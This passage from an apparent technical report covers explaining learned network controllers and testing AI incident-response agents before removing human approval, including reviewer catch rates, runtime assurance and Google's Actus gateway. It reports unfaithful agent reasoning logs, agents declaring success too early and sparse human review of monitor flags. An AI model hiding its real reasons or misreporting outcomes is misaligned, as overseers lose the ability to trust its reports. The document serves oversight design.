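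| Second moment, high quality (chosen) | 50 | −5 | −1 | 44 |

At the first moment, high quality would gain 8 points for the picture but lose 3 for the change and 14 for stalling, so it would come out 9 points worse. At the second moment, it would cause no extra stalling, so it would come out 5 points better. The operator can now see that the two decisions differ because of the risk of stalling.

Nobody can calculate these parts exactly, since they depend on what the network does next, so CrystalBox learns to estimate them. It replays recorded network conditions in a simulator and lets the controller run, sometimes forcing a different first action. It then adds up each part of the reward and trains a separate neural network to predict the sums, leaving the controller unchanged. A prediction takes less than ten milliseconds, whereas simulating a sample of possible futures takes 50 to 250 milliseconds.

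That is fast enough for a live warning when the forecast for stalling passes a limit. In tests on recordings held back from training, CrystalBox caught most long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods caught none. The researchers also used CrystalBox to investigate a controller that lowered picture quality even when conditions seemed good. With the weight on stalling set at 100, the stalling penalty caused most of these drops. At weights of 25 and 10, there were fewer drops, and the penalty caused a smaller share of them.

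CrystalBox needs a simulator, suitable recordings and a reward that splits into meaningful parts. Its forecasts also leave out anything the reward doesn't measure. For example, the reward for the sending-rate controller in the CrystalBox tests covers throughput, delay and loss on the controller's own connection, so an explanation in those terms wouldn't reveal that the controller was crowding out other people's traffic.

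The forecast also comes from a second model, so it may not reflect how the controller reached its decision. The controller might pick medium quality because of some accidental clue, and CrystalBox could still forecast a sensible benefit from that choice. The forecast is more informative when it gives the rejected action the higher total, because then either the controller or the forecast is wrong, and an engineer should find out which.

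### Agua: explanations in networking concepts

Patel, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Agua*, found that Trustee's trees could still be too complicated for an operator. For a streaming controller called Gelato, Trustee produced a tree with 195 questions, or 61 after pruning. Explaining one low-quality choice meant following seven conditions about the buffer, earlier chunk sizes and the quality of upcoming chunks. Agua explains the same choice with phrases such as "extreme network degradation". It builds the explanation in five steps:

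1. A language model reads a survey of the field and proposes concepts that might affect the controller's decisions. An engineer edits the list, and software removes concepts that overlap too much. The final lists had 16 concepts for video streaming, eight for setting the sending rate and ten for detecting attacks.
2. A language model describes each training example in words by filling in a template.
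3. Software compares each description with each concept and rates the match as low, medium or high.
4. A small neural network learns to predict these ratings from the controller's internal state, the list of numbers that the controller computes from its inputs before it chooses an action.
5. A weighted sum learns to reproduce the controller's output from the predicted ratings.

The output is approximately W·c(h) + b, where h is the controller's internal state, c(h) is the set of predicted ratings, and W and b are the weights and constants learned in step 5. To explain a decision, Agua shows how much each concept added to the sum. It needs no language model at this stage, so a single bad description from step 2 has little effect, but a language model that made the same mistake throughout would corrupt the training data.

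The controller, Gelato, had chosen low quality although the buffer was recovering. Agua attributed this mainly to extreme network degradation and slightly to a recent improvement. This matched the measurements, in which the download time for a two-second chunk had risen from one second to three and then fallen to two. Agua can also show what would have favoured medium quality, namely stronger signs of moderate throughput and more weight on avoiding large changes in quality. The controller's decision depended more on throughput than on the buffer, which the operator had been looking at.

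Patel and colleagues summarise Agua's fidelity as 93 to 99%. The table shows the share of decisions on new data that each surrogate matched, with GPT-4o as Agua's language model.

| Controller | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video quality) | 94.6% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Aurora (sending rate) | 21.5% | 23.5% | 93.6% |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 99.1% | 97.7% | 100.0% |

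The difference for Aurora matters because a tree that matches fewer than a quarter of a controller's decisions can't explain that controller. But the comparison favours Agua, which starts from the controller's internal state and so uses the results of much of the controller's processing, while Trustee has to reproduce everything from the raw inputs. Some of Agua's advantage probably comes from using the internal state rather than from the concepts.

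Patel and colleagues used Agua to debug Aurora, whose sending rate swung up and down on a stable network. The explanations kept showing "rapidly increasing latency" just before each cut in the rate. They concluded that Aurora had too little information about delay, so they gave it the average delay and extended its history from 10 measurements to 15. The new version held a steady rate close to the link's capacity. But they also changed two training settings, so the result doesn't prove that the explanations identified the cause. Adding only the delay information would have been a better test.

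Agua can also describe how a network has changed since the controller was trained. Gelato was trained on data collected in April and May 2021. Compared with that data, recordings from June 2024 contained more volatile throughput and rapidly emptying buffers, and fewer stable buffers. A plot of average throughput showed only that something had changed.

The researchers then retrained Gelato only on recordings whose concepts had been rare in 2021. This version gave viewers better quality than one retrained on all the new data, even when the full retraining ran for more than ten million steps. The result is promising, but they compared the method only with full retraining. Simply selecting recordings with low or unsteady throughput, without using concepts, might have worked equally well.

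### Fidelity is not truth

A surrogate can match every decision and still give the wrong reason, as the VPN tree shows. The tree implied that changing bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN recordings to look like ordinary traffic would make the neural network misclassify them every time. Jacobs and colleagues made the change, and the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. They then altered more of the bytes.

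| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree used only three bytes because those were enough to reproduce the neural network's answers, but the recording formats differed in many other places that the network could also use. The tree correctly showed that the network depended on the recording format, but misrepresented how. An engineer who fixed only those three bytes would not have removed that dependence.

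When several clues occur together, many rules produce the same decisions, so fidelity can't show which rule the controller uses. An engineer can find out by changing one clue at a time. If the controller supposedly cut the sending rate because delay was rising, the engineer can replay the same moment with the delay held flat. If the controller still cuts the rate, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

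Agua's concepts may also be incomplete. *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, 2026) tested its three concept lists. It treated each concept as a direction in the space of the controller's internal state, then measured how much of the variation in that state lay along those directions. A complete list would score 100%, but the lists scored 13.3% for video streaming, 8.7% for the sending rate and 12.7% for attack detection.

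These scores are low but well above chance. The internal states had 3,096 dimensions, so eight random directions would cover about 0.3% of the variation on average. The concepts capture something that matters inside the controllers but leave out roughly nine tenths of the variation.

Niedermayer and colleagues argue that much of the remainder is noise, so they also looked only at the largest patterns of variation. The concepts covered patterns that account for about 76% of the variation for the sending rate, which they call "substantial", and roughly 58 to 64% for the other two, which they call "moderate". This second measure is too easy to pass, because if the analysis keeps only the eight largest patterns, almost any eight directions will cover them completely, whatever concepts they stand for. The researchers don't report how random directions would score.

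Neither measure shows whether an explanation includes the reasons that matter, because a tiny variation in the controller's internal state can change a decision and a large one may have no effect. Still, the first set of scores shows that 93% fidelity doesn't mean the concepts describe 93% of what happens inside the controller.

### When two explanations disagree

Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of ... Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, checked two explanation tools, Trustee and SHAP, against each other on detectors that look for attacks in network traffic. For each branch they tested in Trustee's tree, they counted how many of its inputs SHAP also ranked as important. They could compare the tools on three detectors, and concluded that the tools conflicted on Kitsune and ENIDrift but agreed on HorusEye.

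The study doesn't establish how often the tools conflict, though agreement between them wasn't strong for any detector. The tree for HorusEye predicted the detector's output worse than always guessing the average would have, so agreement with it means nothing. Kumar and Thing report an average agreement of 0.167 for Kitsune, but the three scores they list (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.37, almost the same as HorusEye's 0.381.

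Some disagreement is natural because Trustee describes a whole model, while SHAP describes particular decisions. But Trustee's results for Kitsune also varied between research teams. Using the same attack recording and keeping three branches, Jacobs and colleagues obtained a tree with a fidelity of 0.94 that relied on the number of packets. Kumar and Thing's tree had a fidelity of 0.70, and its main inputs included correlations between packet sizes. The two teams sampled the recording differently.

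An operator who saw only one of these trees would have no reason to suspect another existed. A team should therefore run an explanation tool several times on different samples before relying on it, and check its fidelity each time. If the reasons keep changing, the tool isn't yet explaining the controller. Even if they stay the same, replaying situations with one input changed is a better check than running a second tool.

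### What an agent's reasoning log shows

Agents built on language models write out their reasoning as they work, so they seem not to need a separate explanation. AI Operator, for example, displays its investigation step by step. Its log is much easier to read than a decision tree, but an engineer should treat two parts of it differently.

One part records the agent's searches, the results it received and the actions it requested. Other software can record these events independently, so they are good evidence. If an agent recommended draining cell C and the record shows no check on the other cells' capacity, the engineer can see a serious gap without interpreting anything.

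The other part is the agent's written account of why it acted. This can reveal a mistaken assumption, such as an out-of-date cell count, but it may leave out what influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

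An incident can contain similar hints. If an engineer writes "probably cell C again" in the ticket, the agent might settle on cell C for that reason and then produce a plausible argument from the error logs. A reason's absence from the agent's log is therefore weak evidence that it played no part, but a bad reason that does appear there deserves attention.

Patel and colleagues note that researchers can score a surrogate by comparing its predictions with the controller's decisions, but they can't score a language model's free-text description of the controller this way.

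Teams can test an agent's stated reasons the same way they test a surrogate's. They can replay the incident without the engineer's remark, or with normal error logs for cell C, and see whether the recommendation changes. They should run each version several times, since a language model's answers vary. If the agent still recommends draining cell C when the cell's logs are normal, the errors it cited weren't the reason.

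### Do explanations improve the work?

An accurate explanation may not help people do a better job. Paleja, Munje and colleagues tested this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024). They had 50 people play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Each person played four rounds with a machine partner in each of two kitchens. One kitchen required cooperation, and the other rewarded it but let the partners work separately.

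The researchers divided the participants into five groups of ten. Four groups had a partner controlled by a decision tree. Between rounds, the first group could view and edit the tree. The second saw the tree after the machine had retrained itself on their play. The third saw a tree that never changed, and the fourth played with the same partner as the third but never saw its tree. The fifth group had a partner controlled by a neural network and received no explanation.

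Seeing the tree made no measurable difference to the score. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree did better than the other three tree groups, and the neural network beat every tree group except theirs. In the kitchen where cooperation was compulsory, people who could edit the tree did no better than the other tree groups, and the neural network beat all four.

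The neural network was a stronger player than the tree before the experiment began, so its success doesn't show that explanations are harmful. In earlier simulated games, it scored about 403 in the first kitchen, compared with 315 for the tree, and 295 in the second, compared with 171. Weaker play is still a drawback of readable controllers. If a team has to accept a weaker controller in order to understand it, the team must gain at least as much from understanding it as it loses from the weaker play.

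The experiment also does not prove that seeing a tree is useless. With ten people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. The trees had only two or three possible outcomes each, so players could probably work out their partner's habits by watching. An operator has much more to learn about a network controller.

The benefit of editing is the more useful result for a control room. It suggests that an explanation helps most when people can act on it, for example by capping the sending rate in the conditions where the controller misreads delay. However, Paleja and colleagues found that the editor's usability ratings varied widely, and that in one kitchen people who already knew about decision trees improved more.

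The participants were 18 to 32 years old and were playing a game, so the results may not carry over to experienced operators. There is little direct evidence from network operators. The papers that introduced Trustee, CrystalBox and Agua report no experiment in which operators used the explanations to make decisions. Jacobs and colleagues call for such studies. In the closest test for Agua, the researchers compared the language model's descriptions of 16 examples with their own. Skraaning and Jamieson's transparency experiments used licensed nuclear crews, but the automation was hand-designed, not learned.

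To test whether an explanation helps its operators, a team can show them recorded situations, some with the explanation and some without, and ask them to predict what the controller will do next and whether that will cause harm. As in the drills for approval screens, some of the material should be wrong, so that the team can distinguish better judgement from greater confidence.

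## Testing readiness before removing an approval step

A team that can predict its agent's decisions still has to find out how often those decisions are wrong. Before engineers stop approving night-time drains, the team needs to know how often the agent proposes a bad one, how many of the bad ones the engineers catch, and how much harm the missed ones cause. The team can learn some of this from old incidents, but it can learn the rest only by letting the agent act.

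### From replay to acting alone

The order of the tests matters because each one exposes the service to more of the agent's mistakes than the one before. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) rank the tests in much the same order as the table below. They argue that a team should claim nothing for an agent beyond the highest stage it has passed. By that standard, the published evidence is limited. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 only give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two can make changes. Neither of the two has results from a controlled comparison in production.

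| Stage | What the agent does | What the team records | What stops promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Proposes an action from stored evidence | The exact action and target, the evidence used, and cases where the agent rightly declined to act | Any proposal that would have caused serious harm, or a score that depends on hindsight |
| Shadow running | Decides on live alerts, but nothing happens | The agent's decision, the engineer's action and the outcome | Disagreements nobody can explain, or too few cases of the kind the team wants to automate |
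| Action with approval | Acts once an engineer agrees | Approvals, edits, refusals with reasons, review time, reversals, and whether the service stayed healthy | Too many wrong proposals, or engineers who miss them |
| Action without approval in one narrow class | Drains one cell at night when load is below 72% | The same outcomes, plus an expert review of a random sample | Any action outside the class, or more failures than the team agreed to accept |
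| Widening | Takes on one new condition, such as daytime drains | Results for the new condition, kept separate | A case that rests on results from the old condition |

A team can replay hundreds of past incidents overnight. The main danger is hindsight in the records. If somebody added "caused by the 18:58 release" to the ticket the next morning, the agent can read the answer there, so the team has to cut off every log and note at the moment of the alert. Replay also can't show what a different action would have done. If the engineer drained cell C and the agent would have restarted it, nobody knows whether the restart would have worked.

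Testing on a copy of the service with deliberately injected faults fills part of that gap, and network teams can use emulators for this. *NetConfArena* (2026) tests agents on 480 configuration tasks and checks whether the network then behaves as intended, since a router can accept every command and still send traffic the wrong way. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) has 200 troubleshooting scenarios with unreliable user tickets. Teams should include such tickets in their own tests, because users sometimes blame the network for a fault elsewhere.

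Shadow running avoids hindsight because the agent sees live alerts before anyone knows the answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for measuring how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and for collecting realistic cases for later tests. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that interpret satellite images in crises, proposes recording the agent's agreement with human analysts, how often it usefully declines to answer, and how much time it saves.

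A high agreement rate can overstate an agent's readiness. If engineers roll back a release in 80% of incidents, an agent that always proposes a rollback agrees with them 80% of the time. The team should report agreement separately for each action, and hide the agent's answer until the engineer has decided so that it doesn't influence the decision. Shadow running is even less informative for the sending-rate controller, because each rate the new controller chooses would change the delays it measures next, but in shadow running those delays result from the old controller's choices. After a short shadow run to catch absurd decisions, the team has to try the new controller on a small share of live connections.

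An agent's first real outcomes come when it acts with human approval. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes network agents at a large cloud provider that are given more authority based on five measures: success rate, time to resolution, needless or incorrect actions, rollbacks and human overrides. An agent has to keep meeting the threshold on all five for a minimum period. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood failures and act needlessly in under 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers. But the paper doesn't give the thresholds or the number of incidents, so another team can't copy the standard or judge how strict it was. A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because the agent may be performing well or the engineers may be inattentive.

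The first class of actions allowed without approval should be narrow enough for software to recognise, such as night-time drains below the 72% limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) argues that a realistic test has to specify which measurement must not get worse, what triggers a rollback and how quickly someone must respond. A team could also let the agent act alone in a random half of the eligible cases and ask first in the other half, which would show what approval adds. Such evidence is rare, and Zhao and colleagues found only one system in the wider literature with a controlled result from production. That system, Narya, chose from a limited set of preventive actions and was tested in a fifteen-month comparison.

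Promotion and demotion need different rules. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human decision before an agent gains authority for a skill, but takes authority away automatically when quality drops. Malik's agents likewise lose authority for a single type of incident if failures of that type exceed a limit. Restoring approval after two bad drains in a week makes sense even though they may be bad luck, because approval adds a few minutes per drain, while waiting for proof could lead to an outage.

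### How Google builds its tests

To score an agent on a past incident, a team needs to know what the right action was. In *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, an episode of Google's Prodcast, Haria says that for 99% of incidents the company did not know how the on-call engineer had fixed the problem. The logs an agent would need for a replay may also disappear after 20 or 30 days.

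Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the pipeline Google built to deal with this. A language system reads chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, then reconstructs a timeline of what the engineers did and which explanations they considered. Each incident gets a label for the correct response, graded bronze, silver or gold. Automatic rules produce the bronze labels, and human experts verify the gold ones. Software also produces the silver labels, but Google measures their reliability against the gold labels and sets a minimum quality. Google picks incidents of different types for expert review so that common faults don't dominate.

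The calibration matters because wrong labels can raise or lower an agent's score. If 80 of 1,000 silver labels are wrong, a perfect agent would score 92%, while an agent that made the same 80 mistakes as the labelling software would score 100%.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a rolling set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the reasoning and the choice of tools, and ordinary software checks that the final action exactly matches the label. "Roll back" is marked wrong if the label specifies a particular program and version. Exact matching is right for an agent that will act on its own output, since a vague suggestion can't be executed safely. But it can also mark a good alternative as wrong, for example if the agent moves half of a cell's traffic and the engineer moved all of it.

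Exact matching also requires everyone to use words the same way. According to Google's Prodcast, one team used "escalate" to mean passing the problem to another service's engineers, but the word had a different meaning in the incident system, and some people took it to mean raising the severity.

Google collects new gold labels when an engineer declares an incident under control. The system suggests which actions were taken, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. This takes little effort, but it is another approval screen, and a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, which then becomes part of the standard for judging the agent. The engineers on the podcast drew labels from postmortems, which Google writes for large incidents, so those labels may not cover the small, routine actions that a team hands over first.

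Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that agents move from needing approval to acting alone in limited cases after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against gold data. They don't give the rate, the number of incidents, the baseline for significance or the grading model's error rate. With enough incidents, an 85% success rate is statistically significantly better than 80%, but neither rate would justify unsupervised drains. The pipeline is a good model for collecting evidence, but another team would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

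### Where agents fail in 2026 benchmarks

A team can use public benchmarks to decide which mistakes to test for, but not to predict how often its own agent will be wrong. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in working applications with injected faults, in 3,000 trials. The best configuration passed 64.3%. A pass required the service to stay healthy under continued traffic, the repair to survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent to make only permitted changes.

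The most useful result is that agents failed 672 of the 1,638 trials in which they made every change in the reference solution. In 340 of those failures, the agent's only mistake was declaring success too early, while a backlog was still draining or damaged records remained. In another 329, it failed a safety check, often because it went back and altered something it had already fixed. A test that checked only for the right actions would have passed all 672. A replay that matches the final action, as Google's does, therefore needs a live test of recovery alongside it.

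Diagnosis scores are an even weaker guide. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, another 2026 benchmark, in which between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

Most benchmarks also present one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 overlapping faults in an hour, with around six active at once. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The paper contrasts this with SREGym, a benchmark of separate incidents, where leading agents fixed up to 78.5% of them.

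The gap exaggerates the effect of overlap. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, limited each fault to four to twelve minutes, and designed the schedule to be harsher than a normal hour in production. Still, a team that has tested only isolated incidents has no evidence about what happens when two cells fail together, and should keep the approval step for that case.

### How many successes are enough

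Suppose the team wants to show that at most 1% of the agent's drains are wrong. If the true failure rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 straight successes, the failure rate could still plausibly be 3%. Any failure during the test raises the number of trials the team needs.

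| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show at most 1% | Trials needed to show at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

A team with 20 suitable drains a month would need 15 months to complete 299 trials and more than 12 years to complete 3,000. It should choose the number of trials before it starts. If it restarts the count after every failure, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a better than even chance of a perfect run of 299 within 14 attempts.

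Real incidents also violate the formula's assumptions. Suppose 300 successful drains came from 60 outages, with five drains in each. If one correct diagnosis made all five drains correct, the team has only 60 independent successes, and the upper bound is 4.9% instead of 1%. Counting outages rather than drains is safer.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Traffic grows, teams add services, and the agent changes, so a record from January may be a poor guide to the failure rate in June.

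Rare, severe cases are the most serious problem. If one incident in 200 involves two cells failing together, 299 trials will contain only one or two of them on average. Two successes in such incidents give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate, which is almost no evidence. The team has to create such cases in a test system or leave them out of the class of incidents it hands over.

### When approval is worth its cost

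How low the failure rate has to be depends on what approval achieves. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, d the share of those that reviewers catch, L the average loss from a wrong action, and c the cost of reviewing one proposal, including the delay. Approval is worth keeping as long as

p × d × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, d is 40% and L is $50,000. Approval then prevents an average loss of $200 per proposal, so it is worth keeping if it costs $150. If p falls to 0.5%, approval prevents an average loss of only $100 and should be removed. Approval breaks even when p is 0.75%, and the team would need 398 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that the agent is below that rate.

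Reviewers also reject good proposals, which prolongs the incident. If they reject a share f of the good ones and each mistake costs R, the rule becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

With f at 2% and R at $3,000, wrong rejections add about $59 per proposal. This brings the total cost of approval to $209, so the approval step no longer pays for itself even when p is 1%.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reaches a similar threshold for people who check AI drafts. In one example, a reader takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error means ten hours of lost time. Checking takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and it takes 352 clean drafts to show that the error rate is that low.

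The amount of evidence a team needs depends heavily on the loss from a wrong action, so reducing that loss is often quicker than proving that mistakes are rare. For example, if a night-time drain can do only $5,000 of damage because the agent moves traffic gradually, the break-even p rises to 7.5%, and 39 successes are enough.

One weakness of the rule is that L is an average, which can hide one disastrous drain just as an average repair time can. The team should estimate the worst loss separately and keep the approval step wherever it couldn't bear that loss.

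The other weakness is that careless reviewers make approval look less worthwhile. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, approval would save $68 per proposal in the first example, so the rule would remove it, even though the agent's mistakes would still cost an average of $500 per proposal without review. Before dropping the approval step because of a low d, the team should compare improving the approval screen, adding an automatic check and having engineers do the job themselves.

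### Measuring what reviewers catch

A team can measure d by adding proposals it knows are bad to the approval queue. It makes each fake by putting a realistic error into a real proposal, such as naming a healthy cell or using old capacity figures. Engineers know that the team does this, but not which proposals are fake. The control program does not carry out a fake even if an engineer approves it, and the screen identifies the fake right after the engineer decides. The team should not add fakes during a serious incident, since they could distract engineers from the real problem.

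A test with only a few fakes gives an imprecise estimate. If engineers catch 8 of 20, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 64%. In the example above, approval would then save between $96 and $320 per proposal, which is too wide a range to show whether it is worth $150. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to between $152 and $251, and the low end is just high enough to justify keeping approval. The fakes should also be rare, because engineers who see one every hour will read more carefully than usual. At 40 requests a day, with one fake in every 50, collecting results on 100 fakes takes 125 days.

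The result depends heavily on which mistakes the team plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and found that most AI reviewers caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. People may miss different things, but an engineer could easily overlook a capacity check that is absent from the screen, so some of the planted mistakes should be omissions.

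The team can also estimate d from ordinary records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes logging whether people found each defect during review, before release or after release. If engineers refused 12 bad drains and the team later discovered 18 that they had approved, the engineers caught 12 out of 30, so d is 40%. This estimate is probably too high, because some bad drains do no visible harm and nobody discovers them.

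Proposals that nobody reads also count as misses. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. The overall catch rate therefore depends mostly on how well software picks those 50, however careful the reviewers are.

A good record can also lower d. Lijo had an AI model check drafts containing nine figures each. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, the model checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo warns that this is not direct evidence about people. But engineers who have seen 200 good proposals have a similar reason to relax, so the team should keep measuring d for as long as it relies on approval.

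### When the test itself is wrong

Tests built on past incidents usually treat the engineer's action as correct. Suppose an engineer drained cell C at 02:10 and the alert cleared at 02:14, but another team had fixed a faulty database at 02:12. The test's correct answer will be "drain cell C", so an agent that correctly recommends waiting will fail. An agent trained on such examples will learn to drain healthy cells. Zhao and colleagues point out that runbooks (written procedures for incidents) and incident histories preserve old mistakes along with expertise. Experts should check whether the action solved the problem, mark the case as unknown if they can't tell whether it did, and accept all the right answers when there are several.

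A grading model can share the agent's errors. If both tend to attribute failures to the latest release, the agent will write a plausible argument for a rollback and the grader will give it full marks. More graders help only if they make different mistakes. Two graders that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Litvak's results suggest that the mistakes of different systems overlap only partly. For software development, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend strictly separating the agent that writes code from the one that tests it, and the same separation suits incident response. A team should also have experts grade a random sample, including cases the model passed, without seeing the model's marks.

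Updates to an agent's model, tools, instructions or stored knowledge can invalidate evidence that was sound when the team collected it. Google's engineers found that their agent misread events because its tools reported times in different time zones. Changing a tool's time zone could cause the same confusion even if the model stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues recommend replaying representative failures after each update to the model, tools or knowledge. They also recommend returning an agent to shadow running if it starts taking unsupported actions or if the coverage of its monitoring data changes.

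If every new version must be fully retested, a team that sees 20 drains a month and updates its agent every month will never collect 299 results for one version. Comparing versions on stored incidents reduces the work. If the old and new versions propose the same action in 970 of 1,000 incidents, experts need to examine only the other 30. This comparison has every weakness of replay, so the agent should also spend some time in shadow running after a change of model.

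Changes to the service also call for a new test, even if nobody has changed the agent. If a team reduces its service from five equal cells to four, the highest load at which it can safely drain one cell falls from 72% to 67.5%. Every drain should require an engineer's approval until the team has corrected the limit and tested it.

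## Limiting what the system can do without approval

A team that has calculated a safe load limit for its drains needs to enforce it, and software outside the agent can do this by running the same calculation on every request. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions isn't enough, because a language model can misinterpret or fail to follow them. An engineer who checks every request will read less carefully after the first few dozen. If the software checks the load, the engineer can focus on whether a drain is a sensible response to the fault.

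Runtime assurance checks a system's actions while the system operates and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state.

### A backup controller and a rule for switching to it

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design, Simplex, in the 1990s. An advanced controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. A basic controller performs worse, but engineers understand it well enough to show that it keeps the system within its limits. A checker decides at each step which controller acts.

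The checker can't wait until something unsafe happens, because by then the basic controller might be unable to prevent the damage. It has to test whether the basic controller could still keep the system safe after the advanced controller's next action. Let R be the set of states from which the basic controller can do this indefinitely. If the system is in state s and the advanced controller proposes action a, the switching condition is:

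Allow a only if Next(s, a) ⊆ R. Otherwise, the basic controller acts.

Here Next(s, a) contains every state the system could pass through before the next check. A system that starts inside R stays there because each action either passed the test or came from the basic controller. This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network that changes every month.

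For the sending-rate controller, suppose the link carries 100 megabits a second and its queue must not exceed 1,000,000 bits, which is 10 milliseconds of delay. Packets take 10 milliseconds to reach the queue, and the basic controller always sends at 50 megabits a second. The learned controller has been sending at 110 megabits a second and proposes 140 for the next five milliseconds. The packets already on their way will add 100,000 bits to the queue, and the proposed ones would add another 200,000. If the queue now holds 600,000 bits, it would peak at 900,000, so the checker allows the new rate. If it holds 750,000, it would peak at 1,050,000, so the basic controller takes over while the queue is still a quarter below its limit.

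The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If other senders are using 20 megabits a second of the link, the queue gains another 300,000 bits in those 15 milliseconds, and the rate that looked safe at 600,000 breaks the limit. A checker can guard against this by assuming the lowest plausible capacity, but it will then switch to the slower controller more often. A very conservative checker would rarely let the learned controller run.

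Belter and Głąbowski describe two later versions of Simplex. Neural Simplex uses a neural network as the advanced controller. Distributed Simplex gives each agent its own checker, so the safety of the whole system depends on how the separate guarantees combine.

The design fits a cell drain less well. Incidents have no basic controller to fall back on, so the system can only do nothing and call an engineer while users get errors. Nobody could write down R for a data centre with thousands of interacting services either. But the separation between a capable program that proposes actions and a simple one that can refuse them still applies. Zhang and colleagues, who also keep execution outside the model, argue that a system's authority to act should match what it can infer and what it can verify.

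### One drain through Google's gateway

Google's Actus program is a gateway of this kind, since every change an agent wants to make has to pass through it. Suppose AI Operator concludes that cell C is faulty and should be drained. From the description by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the request goes through these steps:

1. **Identity.** The agent uses its own identity, not that of the engineer who built or started it. It has no standing access to production and receives only the permissions it needs, when it needs them.
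2. **Registry.** Actus gives the agent a list of available mitigations, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, filtered for the situation.
3. **Plan.** The agent submits its choice. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan.
4. **Dry run.** Actus rehearses the plan, which is possible because Google requires every tool that agents use to support dry runs.
5. **Checks.** Actus checks the incident, conflicting actions and spare capacity. Rate limits cap how often agents can act, and automatic circuit breakers cut off an agent that gets stuck in a loop.
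6. **Execution.** Actus carries out the plan if the agent has the authority to act alone. Otherwise, it sends the plan to an engineer.
7. **Follow-up.** Actus keeps polling the infrastructure to find out whether the drain succeeded. This is separate from AI Operator's wait for the alert to clear, because a drain can go perfectly and leave the fault untouched.

The first two steps probably do the most to limit harm, because they work even against mistakes nobody foresaw. The capacity check catches only capacity problems, but an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete one for any reason. Engineers call this least privilege. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that it is needed because one bad prompt to an agent with a developer's credentials could bring down Google's serving systems worldwide. Giving the agent a separate identity also lets Google reserve some actions for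 people.

The checks in Actus apply to people as well as agents, which is sensible because a tired engineer can also name the wrong cell. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want infrastructure tools that cannot take down production on their own, whoever calls them.

This is well reasoned, but readers can't easily judge its benefit because Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus refuses a request, how many of those refusals were mistaken, or how many harmful actions got through.

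### Working the capacity check

The gateway uses the same calculation that gave the 72% limit. With five cells of capacity 100, each loaded to 70, draining cell C raises the load on each of the others to 87.5, so the gateway allows it. If each cell were loaded to 80, the others would reach 100, so the gateway would send the request to a person.

This calculation assumes that C's traffic spreads evenly. If the load balancer gives priority to nearby cells and sends half of C's 70 units to cell D, D's load rises to 105, even though the average is still 87.5. The gateway should therefore predict the load on each cell separately.

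It should also use the highest load expected during the whole drain, not just the load at the time of the agent's request. If the load on each cell would have grown from 70 to 78 over the next half hour, the four remaining cells will reach 97.5 before C comes back.

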